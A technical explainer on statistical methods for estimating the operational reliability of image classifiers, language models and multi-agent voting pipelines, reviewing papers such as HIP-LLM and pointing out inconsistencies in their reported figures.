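Simple random sampling is the right choice when the team expects no failures in the tests and wants to prove a low failure rate, because any other division of the tests weakens the bound. It is also right for the first sample after a new camera, a new site or a retraining, when nobody knows whether more confident predictions are still more likely to be correct. If the inputs fall into known strata, such as day and night, the team should at least fix the number of tests in each stratum to match its share of real use, which requires no extra labels.

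A team that is testing a network in familiar conditions and expects at least a few failures can draw half of the tests at random and half from inputs it suspects will fail. Every input then has a selection probability of at least 0.5/N, so no failure gets a weight above 2. If the suspicions are worthless, the variance is at most about twice that of random sampling, as long as failures are rare. DeepEST draws 20% of its tests at random, which raises this limit to about five times.

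In the digit example, labelling 100 images drawn at random and 100 drawn from the low-confidence images would find about 35 failures, compared with about 8 from 200 random draws. The standard error would fall from 0.0139 to 0.0105. The random half gives a Nelson estimate by itself, and the team can check it for failures on images that the network classified with high confidence. If there are more than a few, the team should choose the rest of the images to label at random.

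A team that only wants a precise estimate can stratify the log by confidence or DSA and give the most confident stratum at least half the tests it would get under proportional allocation. If the team needs failures for retraining more than it needs the estimate, it can find more of them by drawing tests in proportion to the score, but it should still draw some at random. In either case, the team has to store each test's selection probability with its result, because the weights can't be calculated later from the labels alone.

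## Counting wrong answers around each test input

Labelling is slow, but one label can serve for more than one test. If a person labels a scan as a seven, the same label applies to copies with slightly different noise, so a team can run the network on thousands of copies without labelling each one. An ordinary test uses only the original scan, and it records a pass if the network reads that scan correctly, even if the network would misread a third of the copies.

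The local probabilistic robustness of a network around an input is the probability that it gives the correct answer to a random variation of that input. Adversarial robustness is much stricter, because it fails if the network gives a wrong answer to even one nearby input.

### When nearby images change the estimate

Suppose the digit reader gets 98% of noise-free scans right. Real scans all contain some noise, and the reader misreads 2% of the noisy versions of digits it reads correctly without noise. If noise never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the reliability in use is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96.

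A team that draws 200 images from the stream will find about 8 failures and estimate a reliability of 0.96, as before. The estimate needs no correction for noise, because each image arrives with its own noise, distributed as in real use. Different noise would change some results from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, but these changes average out.

The estimate goes wrong if the team tests 200 noise-free scans, for instance because someone kept only the sharpest scan of each digit. It will then find about 4 failures and estimate 0.98, which is half the true failure probability. Zhao puts the condition in general terms: an assessor has to model the variation within a demand separately whenever the operational profile leaves out differences that affect the system's behaviour. (The wording of a prompt can be such a difference for a language model.)

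### A sum over small cells

The small cells that Zhao and colleagues used in 2021 to estimate an operational profile also serve as strata for the weighted estimator, and each is so small that it needs only one label. The failure probability is

θ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λ_i is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The calculation has five steps:

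1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells narrower than that.
2. Take each Op_i from the kernel density fitted to the examples.
3. Give each cell its correct label. Any labelled examples in the cell supply it, and the vote among the network's own predictions does so in an empty cell. If a cell contains examples with different labels, set λ_i to 1 as a precaution.
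4. Draw random points in each remaining cell. The share that the network gets wrong is the estimate of λ_i.
5. Multiply and add up.

The third step is necessary because a network can be stable but usually wrong, for example if it answers "dog" to every image.

Suppose that the whole input space consisted of three cells, and that the team tried 1,000 random points in each.

| Cell | Op_i | Standard error of Op_i | λ_i | Op_i λ_i |
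|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 0.037 |

The reliability is 0.963. If the network reads the image at the centre of each cell correctly, a plain Nelson estimate from those three images is 1. In 1,000 tests drawn from real use, about 700 would come from cell A with 7 failures, 250 from B with 10, and 50 from C with 20, so the Nelson estimate from these 37 failures would also be 0.963. However, it would require 1,000 labelled images instead of the three used for the cells.

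The uncertainty comes from both factors:

variance of θ̂ = Σ [λ_i² V(Op_i) + Op_i² V(λ_i) + V(Op_i)V(λ_i)],

where V is the variance of each estimate. In the example, the standard error is 0.0050, compared with 0.0060 for the 1,000 ordinary tests. About two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing exactly how often use falls in cell C. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives a 97.5% upper bound of 4.7% on the failure probability.

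The standard error of a Nelson estimate doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Zhao and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also justify their method by saying that ordinary testing needs large samples because there are so many possible images. The better reason for using their method is that it saves labels.

### What the cells assume

The method needs six assumptions:

- The examples follow the operational profile.
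- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the examples are enough to estimate it.
- All inputs in a cell narrower than this distance share one correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The errors in the estimates of λ_i and Op_i are all independent.

The second assumption has some support. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that differently labelled images in several standard collections were separated by more than the changes that robustness researchers usually study. But the smallest distance between differently labelled images in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows, and some classes have no gap between them, such as cars and vans when the traffic includes pick-ups with canopies. Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring this distance as new labels come in, and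 dividing the space again if the distance changes much.

They concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but defend it as a common simplification that makes the calculation possible. In their main example, the density estimate places a bump 0.2 wide on each data point, while the cells are 0.004 wide. Neighbouring cells share nearly all the same bumps, so their errors rise and fall together. The variance formula leaves out this correlation, so the variance it gives can be far too small.

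### Results on points and small images

The points in a square come from a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility. Zhao and colleagues added the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two artificial sets of points, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Cells examined | Test error | Plain average of λ_i | Cell estimate of θ | Seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.04 |
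| Sparse points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.03 |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.04 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | 6.74 |

Processing the cells one after another would take 42 minutes for the Siemens points, 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. Computers can process many cells in parallel, so the actual wait can be shorter.

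The results for the points are more worrying than the computing time. The cells cover the whole square, and by assumption the data follow the operational profile, so test error and the cell estimate should measure the same quantity. Yet the cell estimate is lower by factors of 3.7, 9.7 and 1.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the networks' robustness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a network that fails on 8% of representative points has a failure probability of about 8%, however its failures are arranged.

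The labels of the empty cells are a more likely cause of the gap. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer wins the vote and becomes the cell's label, so the method counts no errors there. With two classes, the method can never count more than half of an empty cell as wrong. This explanation also fits the table, where the gap is largest for the sparse points and smallest for the dense ones.

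The confidence bound doesn't reveal the problem. For the Siemens points, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.490%, barely above the estimate of 0.489% and far below the test error. (The paper lists 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound only fits if this is the standard deviation.)

On the image collections, the estimates are higher than the test error because the networks often misclassify noisy copies. These estimates cover only the most probable cells in a compressed space. Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of use those cells represent, and it could be tiny. If the compressed digits followed a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, 170,000 cells of width 0.1 would hold about a millionth of all use. Real digits cluster more tightly, so the true share is probably higher. Zhao and colleagues recommend examining enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and counting the rest as failures,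 which would add one percentage point to the estimate.

### Sampling regions around images

Examining every cell is impossible for photographs, so Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, sample regions instead. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. A density fitted to the compressed images gives each image a weight w_i. They then draw k images at random from the dataset, reconstruct them, and surround each one with the region of images in which no pixel differs by more than a chosen radius. The estimate is the weighted average

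θ̂ = Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i.

If only one in a billion inputs in a region is misclassified, simple random sampling will rarely find one. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2019. The method draws noisy copies of the test input, keeps the tenth that are closest to being misclassified, makes small random changes to those, and again keeps the closest tenth. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the rounds continue until the copies are misclassified. In the region around one MNIST image, the method gave a failure probability of about 6 × 10^−19 after about 18 rounds.

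Their final estimates include networks with adversarial training, in which developers train on images altered to fool the network.

| Network | Radius | Regions | Test error | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 70,000 | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 70,000 | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 25,000 | 8.54% | 31.5% |
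| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 25,000 | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The ordinary MNIST network has the same training and test errors as the network in the earlier paper, which estimated its failure probability at 3.65%. The new estimate is 77 times lower, so at most one of the two can be right.

Part of the drop probably comes from the weights. If the dataset follows the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, and weighting them by their density counts their frequency twice. In the stream with 90% clean and 10% smudged digits, the true failure probability is 4%, but weighting each sampled clean image by 0.9 and each smudged one by 0.1 gives (0.81 × 2% + 0.01 × 22%)/0.82 = 2.2%. A plain average over the sampled regions would have been correct.

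There are other reasons to doubt the low figure. The number of regions, 70,000, equals the number of images in MNIST, and 60,000 of those images were training data. The autoencoder also smooths away odd details when it reconstructs an image, and those details may be what makes a digit hard to read.

The variance formula divides by k − 1 even when a few regions carry most of the weight, so 1,000 regions can count as 1,000 pieces of evidence when they provide only as much evidence as ten.

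Density estimates also need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. For a standard kernel estimate, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as many examples in 2 dimensions, 64 times in 8, and 1,024 times in 16. Dong and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and expect it to be easier to handle for self-driving cars, where data are plentiful. They point to faster algorithms and better rules for choosing the width of the bumps, which help with computing time and tuning but can't replace missing data.

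In their safety argument, Dong and colleagues use the estimate as the probability of one basic event in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. For example, an underwater inspection robot that misclassifies a pipe can pass too close to it. They tried this with a simulated underwater robot and a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater robot but appeared to raise it for the ground vehicle, whose average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

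### Whether the noise occurs in use

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by two thirds. Which network is better depends on how often real images contain noise of the assumed kind and strength.

The experiments give no evidence about this. Dong and colleagues based the radius on the distance between differently labelled examples, not on camera measurements. On MNIST it is 0.3, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel may shift by up to 76 of its 255 steps. When they applied the method to a medical model that predicts the severity of Covid-19 in cancer patients, the estimated failure probability rose with the radius. If a team picks the radius without evidence, its estimate therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

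The distribution of the noise matters as much. Both papers assume that every change within the radius is equally likely, on the grounds that inputs so close together differ only by noise. They add that a safety argument would have to justify this assumption for the application. Real disturbances, such as a shadow or a smear on the lens, often change many pixels together. The figure of 6 × 10^−19 holds only for uniform noise. If shadows made the network misread one scan in a million, they would cause nearly all of its failures.

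An assessor rarely knows the true distribution of the noise, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) to report the lowest robustness over a set of possible distributions. To find it, they train a small network to generate noise that makes the classifier fail while keeping every pixel within the permitted change. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on test images with that noise. The table shows the share of correct answers for one CIFAR-10 classifier, counting only images that it classifies correctly without noise.

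| Largest change per pixel | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

At the largest change, uniform noise causes failures in about 3% of cases and the learned noise in 24%, so a tester who assumes uniform noise by default may underestimate the failure rate.

The learned figure isn't a guaranteed lower limit either. Wang and colleagues let the noise in this table depend on both the image and its label, which should make it at least as harmful as noise that depends only on the label. But label-only noise gave a lower score, 64.9%, so the search had not found the worst case. If the distributions are unrestricted, the true minimum equals adversarial robustness, which is close to zero here. A team still needs evidence to decide which distributions are plausible,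 and could start collecting it by photographing the same parked van a hundred times.

Zhao warns that a small numerical distance between two inputs does not prove that they represent the same demand, so people should check a sample of the copies to see whether the original label still applies.

### Counting the same variation twice

Both the 2021 paper and its extension summarise the approach as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness" (DL stands for deep learning). The cell formula doesn't double-count, because each input lies in exactly one cell, but a reader who applies the slogan to an ordinary test result can easily double-count.

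In the digit example, the team that tested noise-free scans measured 0.98 and has to multiply by the robustness of 0.98 to get the correct 0.96. The team that drew its tests from the stream has already measured 0.96. If it also multiplies by 0.98, it gets 0.94 and overstates the failure probability by about half. In recent work, Zhao explicitly rules out this multiplication when the profile and a representative sample already include the variation, because the estimate then already includes the part of the failure probability that local robustness describes.

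The same check applies to the results of Wang and colleagues, whose classifier has a test accuracy of 87.7%. If the test images represent noise-free demands, and the noise in use is as harmful as the learned noise, reliability is about 0.877 × 0.763 = 0.67. If the test images already contain the noise of real use, reliability is 0.877.

Logged images already contain noise, so adding more can also count it twice. If the added noise is independent of the original noise and equally strong, the standard deviation of the total noise rises by 41%, and the network will probably fail more often in testing than in use.

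If the originals are noise-free and the added noise is realistic, testing on noisy copies can make an estimate more precise. The copies of each labelled image form a cluster, so the design effect applies. Suppose the team labels 200 noise-free scans and runs the network on many noisy copies of each. If the network always misreads 2% of the digits and misreads 2% of the copies of each remaining digit, the correlation between copies of the same digit is about 0.5. The 200 labelled scans then give about as much precision as 400 independent tests, and the standard error falls from 0.014 with one copy per scan to 0.010.

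Noise that is too strong can cancel this gain. If the simulated noise made the network misread 5% of the copies instead of 2%, the estimated failure probability would be 6.9%, almost three percentage points too high. Zhao therefore proposes judging noise models by how well they predict failures in later operation, and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework as a whole. The digit team can do a first check by labelling 200 images from the stream. If the copies predict 14 failures and people find 4, the noise model is probably wrong, and the team should use the Nelson estimate from the stream.

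## Estimating the reliability of language models and multi-agent systems

The Nelson estimator also works for language models, but F and T are harder to count. An image classifier returns one label for each image, while a chatbot may exchange a dozen messages with a customer, give an answer that is half right, and give a different answer when asked again.

### What counts as a demand and as a failure

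A demand could be a single prompt, a whole conversation or a finished task. For Zhao's billing chatbot, a demand is one conversation. It starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, goes to a member of staff, gives up or reaches a message limit. The operator has to decide in advance which of these endings are failures.

As with images and vehicles at the toll station, the error rate per reply doesn't determine the error rate per conversation. If conversations have eight replies each and 2% of replies are wrong, between 2% and 16% of conversations contain an error. Some of those conversations may still end well because the customer notices the mistake and the next reply corrects it.

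An agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The natural demand for an agent is the whole task. Zhao wants assessors to count unacceptable side effects as well as judge the final answer, so an agent that repairs a program but deletes the customer's files along the way has failed.

Testers also have to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure. Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 50. If refusals count as failures, its estimated reliability is 1 − 70/500 = 0.86. If they don't, because staff can take over whenever the model declines, the estimate is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. This choice can reverse a comparison between models. Zhao cites *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which found that models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often,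 but also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible but wrong answers more often. Such models look better if refusals count as failures, but may look worse if only wrong answers count.

When answers can be partly right, the Nelson estimator needs a threshold for what counts as a failure. An average grade isn't enough, because a mean of 0.9 could come from answers that are all slightly flawed or from a tenth of them being useless. Zhao's example uses a severity scale and counts failures of severity 3 or higher. These include materially wrong advice, disclosing a customer's private data, and reporting a dispute as resolved when it isn't, but not an awkward phrase.

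Measured reliability also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 basic Python tasks, and it solved 47.1% of them at the first attempt. When one success in three attempts was enough, it solved 49.4%, only six more tasks. If each attempt had an independent 47.1% chance of success, it would have solved about 85% within three attempts, so the model evidently fails on mostly the same tasks each time.

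### What belongs to the tested version

A reliability figure for a chatbot covers both the model and the setup around it. Zhao includes in that setup the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the text-generation settings, the documents the chatbot can retrieve, its filters and permissions, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. The scoring rules and the judge need their own version number.

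Sclar and colleagues (2024), whom Zhao cites, found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. If the operator sets the format, it is part of the version, and the team should test that format. If users choose the format, the team should either test the formats they use, in the proportions in which they use them, or model this local variation separately.

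Providers also change a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A team should therefore test a dated snapshot where the provider offers one.

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to make test results repeatable, unless the service will also run at zero. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, so its accuracy is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it considers more likely. It is then right on every question where its chance of being right was above 1/2, which raises its accuracy to 3/4. A test at temperature zero would therefore overstate the reliability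 of a service that runs at the original temperature.

### Several answers to the same prompt

When a model samples its output, a team can estimate a prompt's failure probability y_i by submitting the prompt repeatedly. Ten answers to one prompt form a cluster, like frames from one video, so they do not count as ten independent demands.

Let B be the variance of y_i between prompts, and W the average of y_i(1 − y_i), which is the variance of a single answer around its prompt's own failure probability. With m answers to each of K prompts, averaging the answers divides W by m but leaves B as it is. Averaging over the prompts then divides both by K:

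variance of θ̂ = (B + W/m)/K.

Miller derives this split from the law of total variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. B and W add up to θ(1 − θ), so with one answer per prompt the formula turns back into the binomial one. (The correlation ρ in the design effect is B/(B + W).)

Suppose the chatbot's failure probability is 0.10, with B = 0.054 and W = 0.036. The table compares two budgets. The first allows 1,000 answers, regardless of how many prompts are used. The second allows €3,000 of spending. Each new prompt costs €6 because an expert has to write a reference answer, and each chatbot answer costs €0.50 to generate and judge.

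| Answers per prompt, m | Prompts (1,000 answers) | Standard error | Prompts (€3,000) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0095 | 461 | 0.0140 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0120 | 428 | 0.0130 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.0141 | 400 | 0.0128 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0175 | 352 | 0.0132 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0240 | 272 | 0.0146 |

If only answers cost money, each should come from a different prompt. When prompts are expensive, a few repeats pay off. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number as

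m = √((W/B) × (cost of a prompt/cost of an answer)),

which is √(0.667 × 12) = 2.8 here. The optimum is flat, and anything from two to five answers per prompt is nearly as good.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much repeated runs help in practice. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times per problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so an interval that treated a model's 495 runs with one prompt as independent was only about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have made the correct interval only 14% narrower than one run per problem. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

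These results hold for one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and W would be larger at higher temperatures. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, W is twice B, and collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. But a second measurement, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), also supports using more questions, because differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on the exam benchmark MMLU. The paper's allocation method therefore used all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt.

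Repeating prompts is also no substitute for adding new ones when a test finds no failures. If a model passes 300 prompts ten times each, the safe 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 1%, based on 300 tests, not 0.1%, based on 3,000. A pilot with two or three answers per prompt is still worthwhile, because B and W can't be estimated separately from one answer per prompt.

### HIP-LLM

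In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published HIP-LLM, a method for estimating a language model's reliability over a stated mix of tasks. They define reliability as the probability that the model completes a specified number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. The Nelson estimator estimates this probability for a single task. A task can consist of several related prompts, but each task has to start in a fresh session with no memory of the previous one.

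The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. It estimates a success probability for each subdomain and weights these by the profile, as in the weighted estimator. Subdomains of one domain share a prior distribution, so results in one inform the estimates for the others. Results in another domain have no effect. If the shared prior has mean μ and is worth ν tests, a subdomain with C successes in N tests gets the estimate

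(C + μν)/(N + ν).

Assessors rarely know μ and ν, so HIP-LLM puts distributions on both and lets the parameters of those distributions vary within intervals. It therefore gives a range of estimates. In a simplified version, suppose an assessor believes that μ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and that this belief should count as much as 30 to 100 tests. After 20 successes in 20 tests, the estimate lies between 0.83 and 0.94. After 1,900 successes in 2,000 tests, it lies between 0.943 and 0.949, because the prior now has little effect.

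(Translating beliefs into parameters takes care. For this same belief, the paper suggests a beta distribution for μ with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. But a = 8 and b = 4 give a mean of 0.67, well outside the stated range.)

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to four models and four public test sets. MBPP and DS-1000 contain programming tasks, and BoolQ and RACE-H test reading comprehension. The table gives the share of tasks that each model got right.

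| Test set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |

GPT-4o did much better on BoolQ than on RACE-H, so its reliability at reading depends mostly on the assumed mix of the two. The researchers tried three mixes, for which the weighted averages are:

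| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| 51.7% | 0.724 | 0.869 |
| 90% | 0.588 | 0.846 |

GPT-4o's chance of completing ten tasks in a row is about 26% with the first profile and 0.5% with the last. The researchers had no usage data to base these profiles on, so they set the baseline weights in proportion to the size of each test set, a method they say isn't suitable for a real deployment.

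Some of the published results don't match the accuracies. Applying the baseline weights to the accuracies gives GPT-4o an overall reliability of 0.68, the lowest of the four models, but the paper reports values between 0.80 and 0.87 for all four and ranks GPT-4o second. The weights imply roughly 8,000 questions, far too many for the prior to explain the gap.

The researchers also compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods on simulated data with a known reliability of 0.586. With 1,900 tests and the true profile, the simplest method estimated 0.578 and HIP-LLM gave a range of 0.574 to 0.582. With ten times as many tests, two of HIP-LLM's three ranges for the median lie wholly below the matching 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the tables contain a mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show that HIP-LLM is more accurate. Its advantage is that an assessor has to state the profile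 and the prior, and can see how much each matters.

A test of conversational memory was also limited. It used a single session for about 300 BoolQ questions and represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed accuracy from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. This changes the estimate but doesn't show how much wider the interval should be when outcomes depend on each other.

### Combining several agents

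Developers often add agents to make a system more reliable, for example a backup that takes over when the first agent fails. Suppose each of the two agents fails on 10% of demands, and the system always notices when the first has failed. If the agents fail independently, both fail on 1% of demands (10% × 10%).

But suppose that one demand in ten is a badly scanned letter. Each agent fails on 82% of these letters and on 2% of everything else, which is 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8% of demands. The backup prevents only about a third of the failures, because it mostly fails on the same letters.

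In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (November 2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems of this kind. They studied a pipeline that looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent in the pipeline reads images of the agency's web page. They ran this agent on three different models, and a program kept each hazard statement that a majority of the available models reported. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole set of statements matched the agency's record.

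Each model received nine substances, ten times each. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have several. The last column of the table assumes a profile in which 20% of demands are of the first type and 80% of the second.

| Configuration | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.001–0.036 |
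| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | – | – | 0.036–0.062 |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012–0.050 |

These ranges come only from varying the prior and leave out sampling error. For each type of demand, the calculation uses

θ_system = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ,

where θ_V is the probability that the voting program itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail. GPT-5-mini never failed, so for substances with several statements Φ is roughly the product for the other two, 0.101 × 0.429 = 4.3%. In those cases, the two weaker models are assumed to outvote the one that is right. (This is slightly pessimistic, because two models that leave out different statements don't outvote the third on either.)

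Voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should compare a redundant system with its best single agent, not its average one. They also found that the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model if the voting program failed on 5% of demands. Adding agents can't reduce the system's failure probability below θ_V, the failure probability of the voting program.

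In the observed vote, the other models corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. The remaining one occurred when a server error caused a call to Gemini to be lost. The other two models then had to agree, but Qwen had left out a statement. Testing the agents alone would not have revealed this weakness in the voting rule.

The calculation assumed that the agents fail independently. To test that assumption, Tunctürk and colleagues let all three agents share a fraction γ of the best agent's failures. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the upper end of the vote's failure probability only from 0.062 to 0.072. But this check can't represent cases where the two weaker agents fail together and the best one succeeds. If all of Gemini's failures had occurred in runs where Qwen also failed, the vote would have failed on about 10% of substances with several statements, more than twice the calculated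 4.3%. None of Gemini's failures occurred in such runs, although independence predicts about three. This is only weak evidence that the two don't tend to fail together, because all of Gemini's failures came from a single substance and Qwen's from three.

Running each substance ten times causes a larger problem. GPT-5-mini's 70 passes came from seven substances, so they support an upper bound of 35% on its failure rate for this type of demand, whereas 70 independent tests would support a bound of 4.2%. When the researchers recalculated with one result per substance, the range was 0.004 to 0.335 for GPT-5-mini and 0.048 to 0.407 for the vote, so the data can't show which is better. The substances were also chosen ad hoc, and the models may have seen their classifications in training.

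When the profile is uncertain, the method uses a range for each type's share. If m_k of M logged demands are of type k, the expected share lies between m_k/(M + s) and (m_k + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to the prior. With 20 demands out of 100 and s = 2, the range is 19.6% to 21.6%. It leaves out sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points here. The researchers had no log, so they declared the 20% share and then varied it from 5% to 35%. This increased the width of the range for the vote from 0.026 to 0.038, so uncertainty about the profile added less than the evidence about the agents had already contributed.

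### Reliability for particular users

Zhao argued in November 2026 that a model has no single reliability, because users differ in the demands they make, as with the mixes of BoolQ and RACE-H, and in what they require of the model. The model that declined 50 of 500 questions had a reliability of 0.96 for an operator with staff to take over those questions and 0.86 for one without. Both figures are correct for their operators, so a better benchmark would not reduce them to one.

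The claim for the billing chatbot requires the 95% upper confidence bound on severe failures to be below 2.5% of conversations. In Zhao's illustration, the estimate is 1.8% and the bound is 2.9%, so the operator should not accept the service. The result doesn't prove the true rate exceeds 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. If failures continued at the same rate, the bound would drop below 2.5% after about 1,450 conversations in total.

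The main practical objection is the number of tests required. Even with no failures, it takes 119 conversations to support a claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%, so separate claims for 20 groups of customers take 2,380. Zhao suggests sharing information between groups through a hierarchical model, which reduces the number of tests needed if the groups are similar. Privacy rules and small groups may still leave too little data, and the assessor should then report a cautious bound or say that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

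### Public benchmarks as evidence

Public benchmarks offer thousands of questions with reference answers, and anyone can run different models on the same questions. A team could make the link to intended use that Zhao asks for by treating a benchmark's subjects as strata and weighting the score for each subject by its share of the team's own traffic. If the weighted failure rate is 8%, but the team finds 30 failures in 200 prompts from its log (15%), the benchmark questions are probably easier than its users' questions.

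The right interval for a score also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. For the benchmark's own questions, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, and the variance is W/(Km). In the chatbot example, with 200 prompts and five answers each, the standard error is 0.006 for those prompts and 0.0175 for new ones like them. Neither figure accounts for users who ask different kinds of questions.

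Models may also have seen the questions in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't access. Hiding the data removes one source of inflated scores, but the hidden questions can still differ from those the models receive in use. For agents, *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, cites a growing number of field reports that describe a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. The response draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and describes its findings as preliminary.

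### What researchers have validated

The variance formula for repeated answers is a mathematical result, and Zhou and colleagues have measured its terms on real models. The methods that turn test results into claims about future use have much less support. HIP-LLM's tests used simulations and benchmarks, not failures in a deployed service. Tunctürk and colleagues compared their calculated vote with votes from the same runs, which checks whether the calculation is consistent with those runs but not whether it predicts new ones. Nobody has validated Zhao's framework as a whole, but Zhao proposes controlled studies to check whether its intervals contain known failure rates.

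The problem of estimating reliability is further from being solved for agents that keep memory between tasks. Their earlier actions change the conditions for later ones, so their tasks are not independent, and HIP-LLM requires independent tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest models with hidden states that change during an interaction, and Zhao leaves a full framework for agents to future research.
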